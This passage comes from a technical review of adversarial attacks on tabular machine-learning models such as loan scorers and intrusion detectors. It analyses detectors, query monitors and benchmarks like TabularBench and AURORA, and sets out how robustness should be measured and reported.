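where $K$ measures similarity and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, z) = e^{-\lVert x - z \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. Its steepest slope is about $0.61/\sigma$, so an attack that moves a row by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most

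$$\frac{0.61}{\sigma}\, d \sum_i \lvert \alpha_i \rvert.$$

A larger $\sigma$ makes the score change more slowly, unless larger weights cancel the effect. However, an earlier study by Han and Rubinstein, which Yadav and colleagues cite, found that carefully making a Gaussian kernel less smooth made these models much harder to attack. That study used gradient attacks, which may have had little gradient to follow because a narrow kernel is almost flat far from the training rows.

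Yadav and colleagues conclude that, on both tabular and image data, kernel machines are more robust than neural networks without adversarial training. The gap reached 40 percentage points on tasks with more than two classes, all of which used images. For tables, they compared a neural network with two kinds of kernel machine on three datasets (personal incomes, phishing and bank marketing).

CaFA, which follows gradients, is the only attack listed for the tabular data. The image experiments also included a black-box attack to check whether the kernel machines appeared robust only because their gradients were unhelpful to an attacker. The tabular comparison needs the same check.

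## Detecting altered rows at prediction time

Even a model trained on altered rows misclassifies some of them, so a lender may also want to check each application as it arrives. Three kinds of check are available:

- A rule check rejects invalid rows, such as a $9,000 loan with the instalment for $10,000.
- An anomaly detector flags incoherent rows, such as an applicant who earns $480,000 and borrows $12,000 at 12%.
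- A query monitor looks for suspicious sequences, such as 40 applications in an hour that differ only by a few hundred dollars of income.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two ways to combine a detector with a classifier of network traffic. In the sequential setup, the classifier blocks traffic it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest to the detector. In the parallel setup, both check all traffic, which gets through only if both accept it. The two setups let the same traffic through, but the detector processes less of it in the sequential setup, while in the parallel setup it doesn't have to wait for the classifier.

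### Rule checks

Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that automated data-quality tools easily catch rows that break the rules. If the rules are exact, a genuine row breaks one only through a recording error, so false alarms are rare. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that enforcing such rules restored a model's accuracy by 34% in one experiment.

A rule check accepts every row that satisfies the data's constraints, including adversarial ones. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports attacks that obeyed the constraints and still caused misclassification rates above 95%. When the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded. A rule check therefore stops attackers who ignore the constraints and makes the others do more work.

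A defender who computes the features from raw data gets part of this protection without writing any rules. In the network-traffic study, saving the altered traffic to a file and reading it back weakened or erased the attack's changes. The study tested one detector, RLD, on altered traffic held in memory and another, FPC, on altered traffic that had been saved and reread. FPC was therefore tested against a weaker attack, and the two detection rates are not comparable.

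### One anomaly detector for each class

An ordinary anomaly detector compares a new row with all genuine rows. Itzhakev and colleagues propose class-specific anomaly detection (CSAD), which compares it only with genuine rows of the class that the model predicts:

1. Split the genuine rows by class and train one detector on each class.
2. Let the model classify the new row.
3. Run the detector for the predicted class.

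Suppose the good borrowers in a lender's records pay between 6% and 11% interest, and the defaulters pay between 9% and 18%. The applicant from the first section, whose rate is 12%, falsely states an income of $50,000, and the model now predicts repayment. A 12% rate is ordinary among all borrowers, but no good borrower in the records pays that much, so the detector for good borrowers can flag the application.

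Itzhakev and colleagues used two standard detectors. One, an isolation forest, cuts the data at random thresholds until each row is alone and treats rows that need few cuts as anomalies. If one applicant earns $480,000 and the rest earn between $20,000 and $150,000, a single random cut on income has a 72% chance of isolating that applicant.

The study set the forest's "max_features" option to one. In scikit-learn, a library with an option of that name, the decimal 1.0 gives each tree all the columns, while the whole number 1 gives it a single column. With one column per tree, the forest could not detect that an income of $18,000 and a loan of $35,000 rarely occur together. The study does not specify whether it used 1 or 1.0, which could affect the forest's results.

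An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode genuine rows and reconstruct them from the code. It reconstructs familiar rows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. For each class $c$, the study flags a row if its error exceeds

$$T_c = \text{mean}_c + 0.5 \cdot \text{sd}_c,$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the errors on held-out genuine rows of that class. If these errors followed a bell curve, the threshold would flag 31% of genuine rows. The reported false-positive rates are only 0.2% to 3.8%, which suggests that a few genuine rows had very large errors and pushed the threshold up. The researchers set the isolation forest to flag the same share of genuine rows as the autoencoder.

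### What the detectors caught

The detectors examined the successful rows from the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and the five transfer attacks. The table shows how many of them the autoencoder flagged.

| Data | False positives | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 1.1–2.0% | 100% | 100% or none, depending on the target model and class | 100% for most attacks |
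| Intensive care | 3.8% | similar to Twitter | fewer than for the boundary attack | 60–90% for two of the five attacks, far fewer for the others |
| Video | 0.2–1.4% | none in one class, 85–100% in the other | 85–100% | 85–100% |

The isolation forest also caught most of the boundary attack's rows but few of the other attacks' rows. Itzhakev and colleagues suggest that the boundary attack is easier to catch because it starts from random values.

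Some of the flagged transfer rows have very small $L_2$ changes, but this does not prove that the changes made the rows incoherent. A barely changed row still looks like its original class, and CSAD compares it with the other class, so a smaller change may make the row look more out of place.

Running the original rows through the detector for the wrong class would separate the two explanations. If the detector flags them as often as the altered rows, it is reacting to the misclassification and not to the attack. The study does not report this control.

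The intensive-care models are right on just under 80% of patients, so CSAD also compares more than a fifth of genuine patients with the wrong class. The 3.8% false-positive rate comes from patients compared with their own class. If the wrong class's detector flagged half of the misclassified patients, the overall false-positive rate would be about 13%. Some of those alarms might be useful, since a doctor would want to know about a wrong prediction, but they would not indicate an attack.

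### Checking the explanation as well as the values

Itzhakev and colleagues also look for anomalies in SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They record the range of each feature's SHAP values in genuine rows and flag a new row if any of its SHAP values falls outside the range for that feature.

This test cannot work on the two-tree lender's model. Suppose three quarters of the lender's applicants earn at least $50,000. The income tree contributes +0.2 for them and −0.6 for everyone else. These contributions average to zero across applicants, so the SHAP value of income is always +0.2 or −0.6. Every honest applicant whom the lender approves has +0.2. The applicant who falsely claims $50,000 also has +0.2, so the test finds no anomaly. In deeper trees, a feature's contribution also depends on the other features, so an altered row can produce a value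 that no genuine row has.

The next table gives the share of successful altered rows that the SHAP test flagged using class-specific ranges. The intervals cover the four target models and, for transfer, the five versions of the attack.

| Data | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 26.4–100% | 30.8–96.7% | 22.0–100% |
| Intensive care | 0.1–29.0% | 0.2–19.4% | 0.0–22.3% |
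| Video | 5.3–66.6% | 1.5–87.6% | 0.0–90.3% |

The two approaches catch different rows. On the Twitter data, the values of HopSkipJump's rows looked normal when the target was XGBoost or a random forest, but the SHAP test flagged 67.6% and 30.8% of them, respectively. On the video data, the autoencoder flagged at least 85% of the transfer rows aimed at the random forest, while the SHAP test flagged none from three of the five versions. The paper therefore recommends monitoring both feature values and explanations. This is reasonable if the defender can tolerate the extra false alarms, since a system that raises an alarm whenever either test does produces the false alarms of both.

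### Does the class-specific test detect more?

Itzhakev and colleagues claim that CSAD works better than comparing a row with all genuine rows. They support this by comparing SHAP tests that use each of the two kinds of range. The most striking results come from the random forest on the video data.

| Attack | Flagged, range over all classes | Flagged, range of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
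| Boundary | 0.0% | 66.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Transfer, random features | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Transfer, GradientBoost ranking | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Transfer, LightGBM ranking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Transfer, XGBoost ranking | 0.0% | 68.8% |
| Transfer, random-forest ranking | 0.0% | 79.0% |

The jump from 0% to 87.6% is plausible because the attacker cannot change 14 of the 23 video features, and those 14 may still push the prediction towards the original class. Their contributions would then be normal for the data as a whole but abnormal for the predicted class.

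However, the class-specific test's higher detection rate doesn't show that it is a better test. Each class's range lies within the range over all classes, so the class-specific test flags every row that the general test flags, and usually more, whether the rows are altered or genuine. Lowering any detector's alarm threshold also tends to flag more rows of both kinds.

For the same reason, the class-specific rate should never be lower than the general rate, but it is lower in 9 of the 84 comparisons, including two in the table above. It is higher in 69 and equal in 6. The two tests must have used different altered rows or different genuine rows. The Twitter results contain further evidence. One transfer attack fooled the random forest on 37 rows. The class-specific rate of 75.7% is 28 of those 37, but no whole number of them gives the general rate of 75.0%.

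A fair comparison would set both tests to the same false-positive rate on held-out genuine rows. The study gives no false-positive rate for either SHAP test, and a rough calculation suggests that it could be high. If $n$ genuine rows all have different SHAP values for a feature, the next genuine row falls outside their range with probability $2/(n+1)$, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With $d$ features, the expected number outside their ranges is

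$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

The Twitter data have 115 features, and the three quarters of rows used for training cover about 3,728 users, about 408 of them hateful. A new genuine user would average 0.06 features outside the overall ranges, and a new hateful user would average 0.56 outside the ranges for hateful users. If the features were independent, the test would flag 6% of genuine users with the overall ranges and 43% of hateful users with the class ranges. The true rates are probably lower, because features are correlated and tree models often produce the same SHAP value for many rows. Without a measured rate, nobody can tell whether flagging 22% of altered rows is better than chance.

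### One correct alarm in 43

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered rows and flags 3.8% of genuine ones, the autoencoder's rate on the intensive-care data, and that one row in 1,000 is an attack. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.038 \times 0.999} \approx 2.3\%.$$

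Out of 100,000 rows, the detector flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 3,796 genuine rows. A lender that automatically rejected every flagged application would turn away about 42 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. Having a clerk review the flagged rows could still be worthwhile. At $5 per review, finding one attack costs about $216, which is worth paying to stop a $2,000 fraud but not a $40 one.

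If one row in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be correct in about 47% of its alarms. Detectors usually catch fewer attacks when the false-positive rate is that low. For this reason, *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) evaluates detectors at a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, its best detector for network flows caught an average of 25.5% across the categories of network attack. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2.5% of that detector's alarms would be correct.

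### Monitoring the sequence of queries

A query monitor can detect an attack in progress even if each row looks normal. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of past queries and looking for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial input. Their monitor computes the average distance from each new query to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the history,

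$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert,$$

and raises an alarm if this is too small. *Blacklight* (2020) makes the search faster by storing a set of hashes for each query, called a fingerprint, and counting matches. Both systems were designed for images, where two unrelated photographs are rarely near-copies of each other.

In a table with few columns, genuine rows can be very close together. With the standard deviation of $30,000 used earlier, two honest applicants with incomes of $48,000 and $50,000 who want the same loan on the same terms are 0.07 standard deviations apart. HopSkipJump's probes in the seven-feature loan example were 0.14 from their centre. A monitor that flagged rows as close together as the probes would also flag the two applicants, unless it also compared something else, such as their dates of birth.

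*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies accidental similarity between queries as a source of false alarms in monitors that compare queries one pair at a time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of such monitors and studies how the trade-off between detection and false positives affects an attack's progress. Changing the threshold only trades missed attacks against false alarms, so reducing both requires a better way to measure similarity.

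There is little evidence from tabular data. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to features of network flows, with a separate history for each IP address. It suggests that the defender could delay banning an address so that the attacker doesn't learn which query led to detection. But a defender who keeps a separate history for each address or account will miss an attacker who uses several.

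*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) reports the most detailed test. Its data describe Android and Windows programs using 10,000 to 58,975 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program uses a particular function. MalProtect keeps one history of up to 10,000 queries from all users and combines four kinds of signal.

| Signal | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Distance to the most similar earlier query | the average distance between training rows |
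| Most features shared with an earlier query | the average number shared between training rows |
| Number of features present | the training rows, and recent queries |
| Autoencoder error | the largest error on training rows, and recent queries |

A small model trained on simulated attacks uses these signals to predict whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, MalProtect returns "malware", so the attacker sees an ordinary rejection.

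Rashid and Such compared MalProtect with three older approaches: a monitor based on the number of differing features ($L_0$); PRADA, which checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution; and the nearest-neighbour monitor (SD). The table shows the share of malware samples that evaded detection when the attacker had label access and the training data but did not know about the monitor.

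| Data | No monitor | $L_0$ | PRADA | SD | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The table somewhat exaggerates MalProtect's lead because the figures for MalProtect and for no monitor come from MalProtect's best case, while the others are averages. The older monitors are still clearly weak. These attacks copy features from harmless programs into a malicious one, and consecutive queries can differ much more than they do in an image attack, which makes small changes at each step.

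MalProtect needed only about two to six queries to detect an attack. Its most influential signal was the autoencoder error compared with the training rows, which requires no query history. The similarity signals mattered less. Much of MalProtect's success may therefore come from anomaly detection on single rows. That would also explain why Rashid and Such found some protection against transfer attacks, which leave no sequence of queries to monitor.

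They report that MalProtect's false-positive rate stayed close to that of the unprotected classifier, whereas PRADA's was high on nearly all the datasets. In these tests, however, 10% to 90% of the queries were adversarial. At 10%, about 70% of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example would be correct, compared with 2.3% when one row in 1,000 is an attack. MalProtect's accuracy of over 90% is therefore weak evidence of how many of its alarms would be correct in normal use.

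The reported memory use is also too low. The paper gives 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries, or 8 bytes per query, but a query with 10,000 yes-or-no features takes 1,250 bytes without compression. At that size, the history would still need only 12.5 MB, so memory is unlikely to be an obstacle. Speed may matter more, because checking a query against the full history took up to about 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the history's length.

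A defence can also mislead the attacker instead of raising an alarm. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe a method that monitors network traffic for signs of probing and then slightly alters the features the attacker seems to be exploiting, which makes the attacker's observations unreliable. They list manual tuning and false positives among the weaknesses of existing detect-and-reject defences, and report that their method confuses attackers without reducing the accuracy of intrusion detection. But it still has to detect probing, so false alarms remain possible. In lending, a false alarm would mean altering an honest customer's data before deciding on the loan.

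### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and has to get past both the model and the detector. Simonetto and colleagues included only defences based on adversarial training and synthetic data in TabularBench. They argue that adversarial training is the only reliable kind of defence because all others have proved ineffective against adaptive attacks, and they cite work by Tramèr and colleagues and by Carlini.

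Itzhakev and colleagues provide no evidence against this view, because their attacks aimed only to fool the classifier. They applied the detectors to the finished rows, and they leave models with built-in defences to future work. HopSkipJump fooled the random forest on 50.0% of the video rows, and the SHAP test flagged 87.6% of those, so 6.2% of the attacked rows would have fooled the classifier without being flagged. An attacker who knew about the test and adapted to it could do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

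Rashid and Such did run an adaptive attack on MalProtect, using the two Android datasets. Knowing how the monitor worked did not significantly increase the attacker's evasion and sometimes reduced it. This is only weak evidence against the claim that every such defence fails, because the defence's own designers wrote the attack. They also suspect that the changes meant to make the attack look normal removed some of the features that made the program pass as harmless, which would make the attack a poor measure of the worst case.

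The case against monitors that rely on similarity alone is stronger. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the defence and introduced a class of attacks against such monitors in the same paper. *Query Provenance Analysis* cites later adaptive attacks that keep their queries just dissimilar enough to avoid an alarm.

Still, Simonetto and colleagues' statement is too broad as a guide for someone running a tabular model. Adversarial training is not always reliable either, since it made some of the networks in their own results useless. An exact rule check also keeps working when the attacker knows about it, because a $9,000 loan with the wrong instalment is still invalid. Anomaly detectors and query monitors can catch attackers who don't know about them but may not catch those who do, so a defender should not count their published detection rates as robustness until someone other than their designers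 has attacked the model and detector together.

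## How robustness should be measured

Suppose a tester attacks 100 rows that a model classifies correctly. The first attack ignores the rules of the data and makes the model misclassify 80 rows, but only 10 of those 80 are valid after the changes. The second attack follows the rules and produces 45 valid rows that the model misclassifies. The tester could report a robust accuracy of 20% by counting every success of the first attack, 90% by counting only its valid successes, or 55% by using the second attack.

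| Attack | What counts as a success | Successes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | any misclassified row | 80 | 20% |
| Ignores the rules | only valid misclassified rows | 10 | 90% |
| Follows the rules | only valid misclassified rows | 45 | 55% |

The 20% makes the model look too weak because it includes successes with rows that no real applicant could submit. The 90% makes it look too strong because an attacker who knew the rules would have looked for valid rows in the 70 cases where this attack produced invalid ones. The 55% is the most useful of the three, but it is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed on more rows.

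Combining the attacks can lower that limit. If the first attack's 10 valid successes were all on rows where the second attack failed, the two attacks together succeed on 55 rows and robust accuracy falls to 45%. A tester should therefore count a row as robust only if every attack in the test failed on it.

The example also resolves an apparent disagreement. Silva and colleagues warn that unrealistic rows make models look more vulnerable than they are, which happens when invalid rows count as successful attacks. Simonetto and colleagues warn that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are, which happens when invalid rows count as failed attacks.

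### How TabularBench scores a network

TabularBench scores each network in four steps:

1. Take the test rows of one critical class, such as phishing addresses or bad loans, that the network classifies correctly.
2. Attack them with CAA, the combination of CAPGD and MOEVA.
3. If an altered row breaks a rule or is more than an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 from the original, put the original row back, which counts as a failed attack.
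4. Count the rows that the network still classifies correctly.

Attacking a single class makes sense because a phisher gains nothing from making a legitimate address look like phishing. The attacks are partly random, so Simonetto and colleagues report averages over five random seeds. The standard deviation was usually below one percentage point, but it reached 4.9 points for one network on the botnet data.

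The attacks target only rows that the network classified correctly, but the published percentages make sense only as shares of all rows in the critical class, including those the network already got wrong. This changes how to read the loan data results for STG, one of the network designs.

| Training of the STG network | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under attack | Success rate on attacked rows |
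|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 53.6% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 22% |

The attack succeeded about equally often against both networks. The fall from 53.6% to 12.1% therefore reflects the second network misclassifying most bad loans even without an attack, rather than a loss of robustness. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only if the tester attacks just the correctly classified rows and uses those same rows as the denominator for both measures.

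TabularBench publishes more than 200 evaluations on an online leaderboard, where other researchers can submit new models and defences. A 2024 snapshot ranks STG networks on the botnet data by robust accuracy. Under attack, the top network catches 98.3% of botnet rows and an undefended network lower in the ranking catches 95.3%, a difference of 12 rows out of about 407 in the test set. But judging by the reported precision, the top network also raises about 31,000 false alarms, compared with 7 for the undefended one.

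The leaderboard also shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the predictions match the true classes and is near zero for a useless model. The coefficient is 0.07 for the top network and 0.97 for the undefended one, so sorting by this column would reverse their order. Small gaps in the ranking mean little. For example, the second and third networks differ by a fifth of a row, averaged over the five seeds.

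### Attacks that ignore the rules

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked every network without using the rules but still counted invalid rows as failed attacks, as in the 90% case above. The results below are for phishing networks with ordinary training.

| Network | Robust accuracy, attack ignores the rules | Robust accuracy, attack follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
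| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

A developer who relied on the first column would choose RLN, which catches only about one in nine phishing addresses when the attacker follows the rules. The first kind of test is even less informative on the loan data. There, the attack that ignored the rules had almost no effect on any network with ordinary training, so robust accuracy was nearly the same as accuracy without an attack. RLN scored 68.3% against that attack and 0.0% against the one that followed the rules.

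With ordinary training, robustness to the first kind of attack was correlated with robustness to the second on two of the four datasets that Simonetto and colleagues analysed, so their conclusion that the two are unrelated is too strong for those datasets. The correlation was 0.62 on intensive care (p = 0.00025), and the p-value on phishing was 0.0053, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. After adversarial training, each network's two phishing scores in the table were within three points of each other.

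The attack that ignored the rules may also have been weaker than necessary. In the 2023 tests in the section on surrogate models, CAA without the rules cut accuracy on the phishing data to 13.1% for TabTransformer and 22.4% for RLN, far below the 82.5% and 90.1% here. The networks appear to be the same, since their accuracy without an attack is identical. With the 2023 figures, the test without rules would have ranked VIME, RLN and TabTransformer correctly. The advice still holds, because a tester cannot know in advance whether a test without the rules will be misleading.

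Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because it can hide differences between models that a curve over several budgets would show. Simonetto and colleagues repeated their tests with distance limits from 0.25 to 5 and with shorter and longer searches. The adversarially trained TabNet network for phishing had a robust accuracy of 91.8% at a distance of 0.5 but 0% at a distance of 5, while TabNet networks also trained on synthetic rows stayed above 40%.

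### What 53 studies of attacks tested

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduced attacks on tabular models and checked each for eight practical considerations. They counted a consideration only if the study built it into the attack or the tests, not if the study just mentioned it as future work.

| Consideration | Question | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often does the attack succeed? | 53 |
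| Feasibility | Do the altered rows obey the rules? | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Do the data fit a realistic attack? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time, memory or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Transferability | Do rows prepared on one model fool another? | 15 |
| Plausibility | Do the altered rows look realistic? | 11 |
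| Semantic preservation | Do the altered rows keep their true class? | 6 |

A typical study covered about four of the eight. Two covered seven, and one measured only how often its attack succeeded.

Although 44 of the 53 studies addressed feasibility, few did so fully. Types and ranges were enforced in 38 studies, immutable features were kept fixed in 33, and relations between features were respected in 28, but only 13 studies did all three. Similarly, 19 studies tested defences, but 15 of them tried only one.

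The studies are also hard to compare. They used 61 datasets, and more than half of these appear in only one study. It is hard to imagine an attacker for one of them, a set of iris flower measurements from the 1930s. Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code. Most studies that measured efficiency reported running time, and only two reported both running time and the number of queries. Only one study, on credit scoring, measured success by how much money the bank lost.

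The review excludes papers mainly about defences or benchmarks, so its counts cover only research on attacks. Three of its authors also built TabularBench, which the review calls a step in the right direction but limited in scope.

### AURORA's discount for distant rows

TabularBench counts an attack as a complete failure even if the row it produces is just outside the distance limit. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, instead gives less weight to successes beyond a threshold $T$, which is twice the number of categorical features plus the medians of the numerical ones (see the section on distance).

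A dataset with three categorical features and medians that add up to 1.5 has $T = 7.5$. If a successful attack produces rows at a distance of 10.5, the excess is 3, and each success counts as

$$1 - \frac{0.9 \times 3}{7.5} = 0.64.$$

AURORA also checks one-hot columns for three faults: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active category, and no active category. Beyond the threshold, each fault increases the distance by $T/10$ times the number of categorical features. In the example, one fault adds 2.25, which raises the excess to 5.25 and lowers the weight to 0.37. AURORA does not check rules that link different features, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work.

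They tested the tool on CatBoost, a boosted-tree model they had trained to recognise network intrusions from two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. They attacked 1,000 rows with several methods, including A2PM, which changes numbers within observed ranges and swaps sets of categories that occur together. For attacks designed for images, they tried both the original version and one that repairs types and categories at the end.

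| Attack | Typical distance | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump, original | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |

The original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold 0 or 1, so the discount removed almost all of its apparent success. The repaired version kept its full weight because its typical distance was 4.0, just under the threshold of about 4.05. Switching a category adds 2, so this distance suggests that the typical row had changed both the protocol and the connection state. AURORA does not check whether the two are compatible. For example, resets exist in TCP but not in UDP, so a UDP connection in a reset state would be impossible.

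The published figures also imply that AURORA applies one weight to an entire attack, based on the median distance of its rows, although the paper describes penalties for individual samples. This can make the score jump oddly when the median shifts. Suppose $T = 4$ and an attack has 100 successes, 60 at a distance of 2 and 40 at a distance of 200. The median is 2, so all 100 count fully. If 40 are at a distance of 2 and 60 at 200, the median is 200 and all 100 successes together count as about 0.1 of a success. Weighting each row separately would give about 60 in the first case and 40 in the second.

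### From distances to a robustness score

AURORA combines three percentages into a score from 0 to 100:

$$100 - \frac{\text{DAASR} + \text{DAMR} + \text{AD}}{3}.$$

DAASR is the discounted success rate when the attacker wants a particular class, here "harmless". DAMR is the discounted share of predictions that change at all. AD, the attack deterioration, is the undiscounted relative loss of accuracy. The tool gives one score for the average over all attacks and another for the strongest attack of each kind.

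| Attacks used | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM and the repaired versions | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |

On AURORA's scale, the average score of 65 means "robust" and the worst-case score of 13 means "not robust". The average is much higher partly because it includes ZOO, an attack that never changed a prediction. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's scores, and CatBoost's scores are flat between thresholds. Without ZOO, the average would fall to roughly 53, or "moderately robust". A tester can therefore raise the average by adding ineffective attacks, even though a real attacker would choose A2PM. Adding such attacks does not raise the worst-case score.

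The scores of 83 and 73 are misleading because the original attacks mostly produce invalid rows. Silva and colleagues include them to show how a user could misjudge a model. The discount stops invalid rows from counting as successes, but it cannot make up for a poor attack. The same thing happened in the opening example, where the attack that ignored the rules left the model at 90%. If AURORA had also discounted the loss of accuracy, its worst-case score for the original attacks would have been almost 100.

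### Should a distant but feasible attack count less?

Silva and colleagues give distant rows less weight because they regard them as unrealistic. Kireev and colleagues would count any change the attacker can make and afford, however large, and set budgets by cost rather than size. Some studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review take a similar view. One argues that phishing doesn't require invisible changes. Another argues that a tester should judge plausibility on the original object, such as the web page, because a large change in the features can be hard to notice there.

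The case for giving a successful attack full weight, regardless of distance, is stronger when the altered row is feasible and nobody compares it with the original. A bank loses the same amount to a fraudulent payment whether its features moved by 2 or by 20. A lower weight would be justified if distant rows were more likely to be caught. For example, if clerks stopped 36% of altered applications at a certain distance, the right weight for calculating expected successes would be 0.64. AURORA's formula uses no such detection rate. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested the usual measures of imperceptibility against human judgement, so their own limit of 0.5 is also a convention.

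*TabAttackBench* reports success and imperceptibility separately, so it doesn't have to choose how to weight them. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 rows with small changes and another on 90 rows with large ones. TabularBench would count none of the 90 if they all exceeded its limit, and AURORA would discount them. *TabAttackBench* would show both results, so a bank with no human reviewers could focus on the second attack, while a bank with careful clerks could focus on the first.

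Measuring success and imperceptibility separately preserves more information, but the figures are only as good as the attacks and data behind them. He et al. also measured the two separately, but they chose attacks from image benchmarks and left out two leading attacks designed for tables because these did not meet their selection criteria. Their five datasets include breast-cancer diagnoses, which it is unclear anyone would want to alter. Such a test can compare how much different attacks change the data, but it gives little idea of how well a fraud detector would hold up against a fraudster.

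### What a report should state

No single paper proposes a complete standard. The next table combines recommendations and good practice from several, with invented examples for a lender.

| Item | Example | Who recommends or practises it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker sees only "approve" or "reject" | Dyrmishi and colleagues separate attacks that use scores from those that use labels |
| Query budget | 500 queries per application | Dyrmishi and colleagues call query counts critical for black-box attacks |
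| Mutable features | Income, amount, term and employment status | Dyrmishi and colleagues list mutability as a separate constraint |
| Rules | The instalment must be correct to the cent, and invalid rows count as failures | Simonetto and colleagues enforce this in TabularBench |
| Denominator | 300 defaulters whom the model rejected before the attack | Nassiri and colleagues attack only correctly classified rows |
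| Noise control | Random valid changes within the same budget | Nassiri and colleagues compare their attack with random noise |
| Adaptive test | The attacker knows about the anomaly detector | Dyrmishi and colleagues ask for attacks designed around the defence |

These papers differ most in the rules they enforce. TabularBench enforces relations between features, AURORA enforces types and categories, and Nassiri and colleagues enforce almost no rules. Nassiri and colleagues say this openly, so readers know how far to trust the result. If a paper doesn't state its rules, readers can't tell which of the three percentages in the opening example it reports.

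There is no agreed measure of effort either. AURORA reports time, 0.17 seconds for A2PM and 196 seconds for the repaired HopSkipJump, but a faster computer would change those figures. An outsider limited to ten queries a day needs to know how many queries an attack takes.

Measuring transfer attacks requires extra care with the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 100 rows, 60 of them fool the surrogate, and 30 of those also fool the target. Dyrmishi and colleagues calculate the transfer rate by dividing by the rows that fooled the surrogate, which gives 50%. Itzhakev and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing by all the attacked rows, which would give 30%.

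If a table's columns are linked by exact relations, the rows in a noise control need the same repairs as the attacked rows. Without them, almost every noisy row in a loan table, for example, would have the wrong instalment and count as a failure, making the attack look better by comparison than it is. Nassiri and colleagues also submit unchanged rows twice. If 3% of these rows received a different prediction the second time, a similar share of the attack's apparent successes could be due to an unstable model.

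Their data preparation is also worth adopting. They removed 722,725 duplicate rows from one network dataset, about 41% of the total, because duplicates of training rows in the test set inflate a model's measured accuracy. They also dropped any feature that could correctly classify more than 97% of rows by itself.

What counts as an adaptive test depends on the defence. For adversarial training, TabularBench's attack is already partly adaptive, because CAPGD follows the defended network's gradients. A defence that hides gradients could disable CAPGD and leave only MOEVA's short search, so a tester would need to design a different attack. If the defence includes a detector, a row should count as a success only if it gets past both the classifier and the detector.

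A lender could then report its results as follows. The test set has 400 defaulters, and before the attack the model rejected 300 of them, along with 38% of good borrowers. The attacker saw only the decisions, had 500 queries per application, knew the instalment formula and could falsify four features. The attack got valid applications approved for 90 of the 300 defaulters, while random valid changes within the same budget got 20 approved. The success rate is therefore 30%, and robust accuracy is 70% on the attacked rows, or 52.5% on all 400 defaulters.
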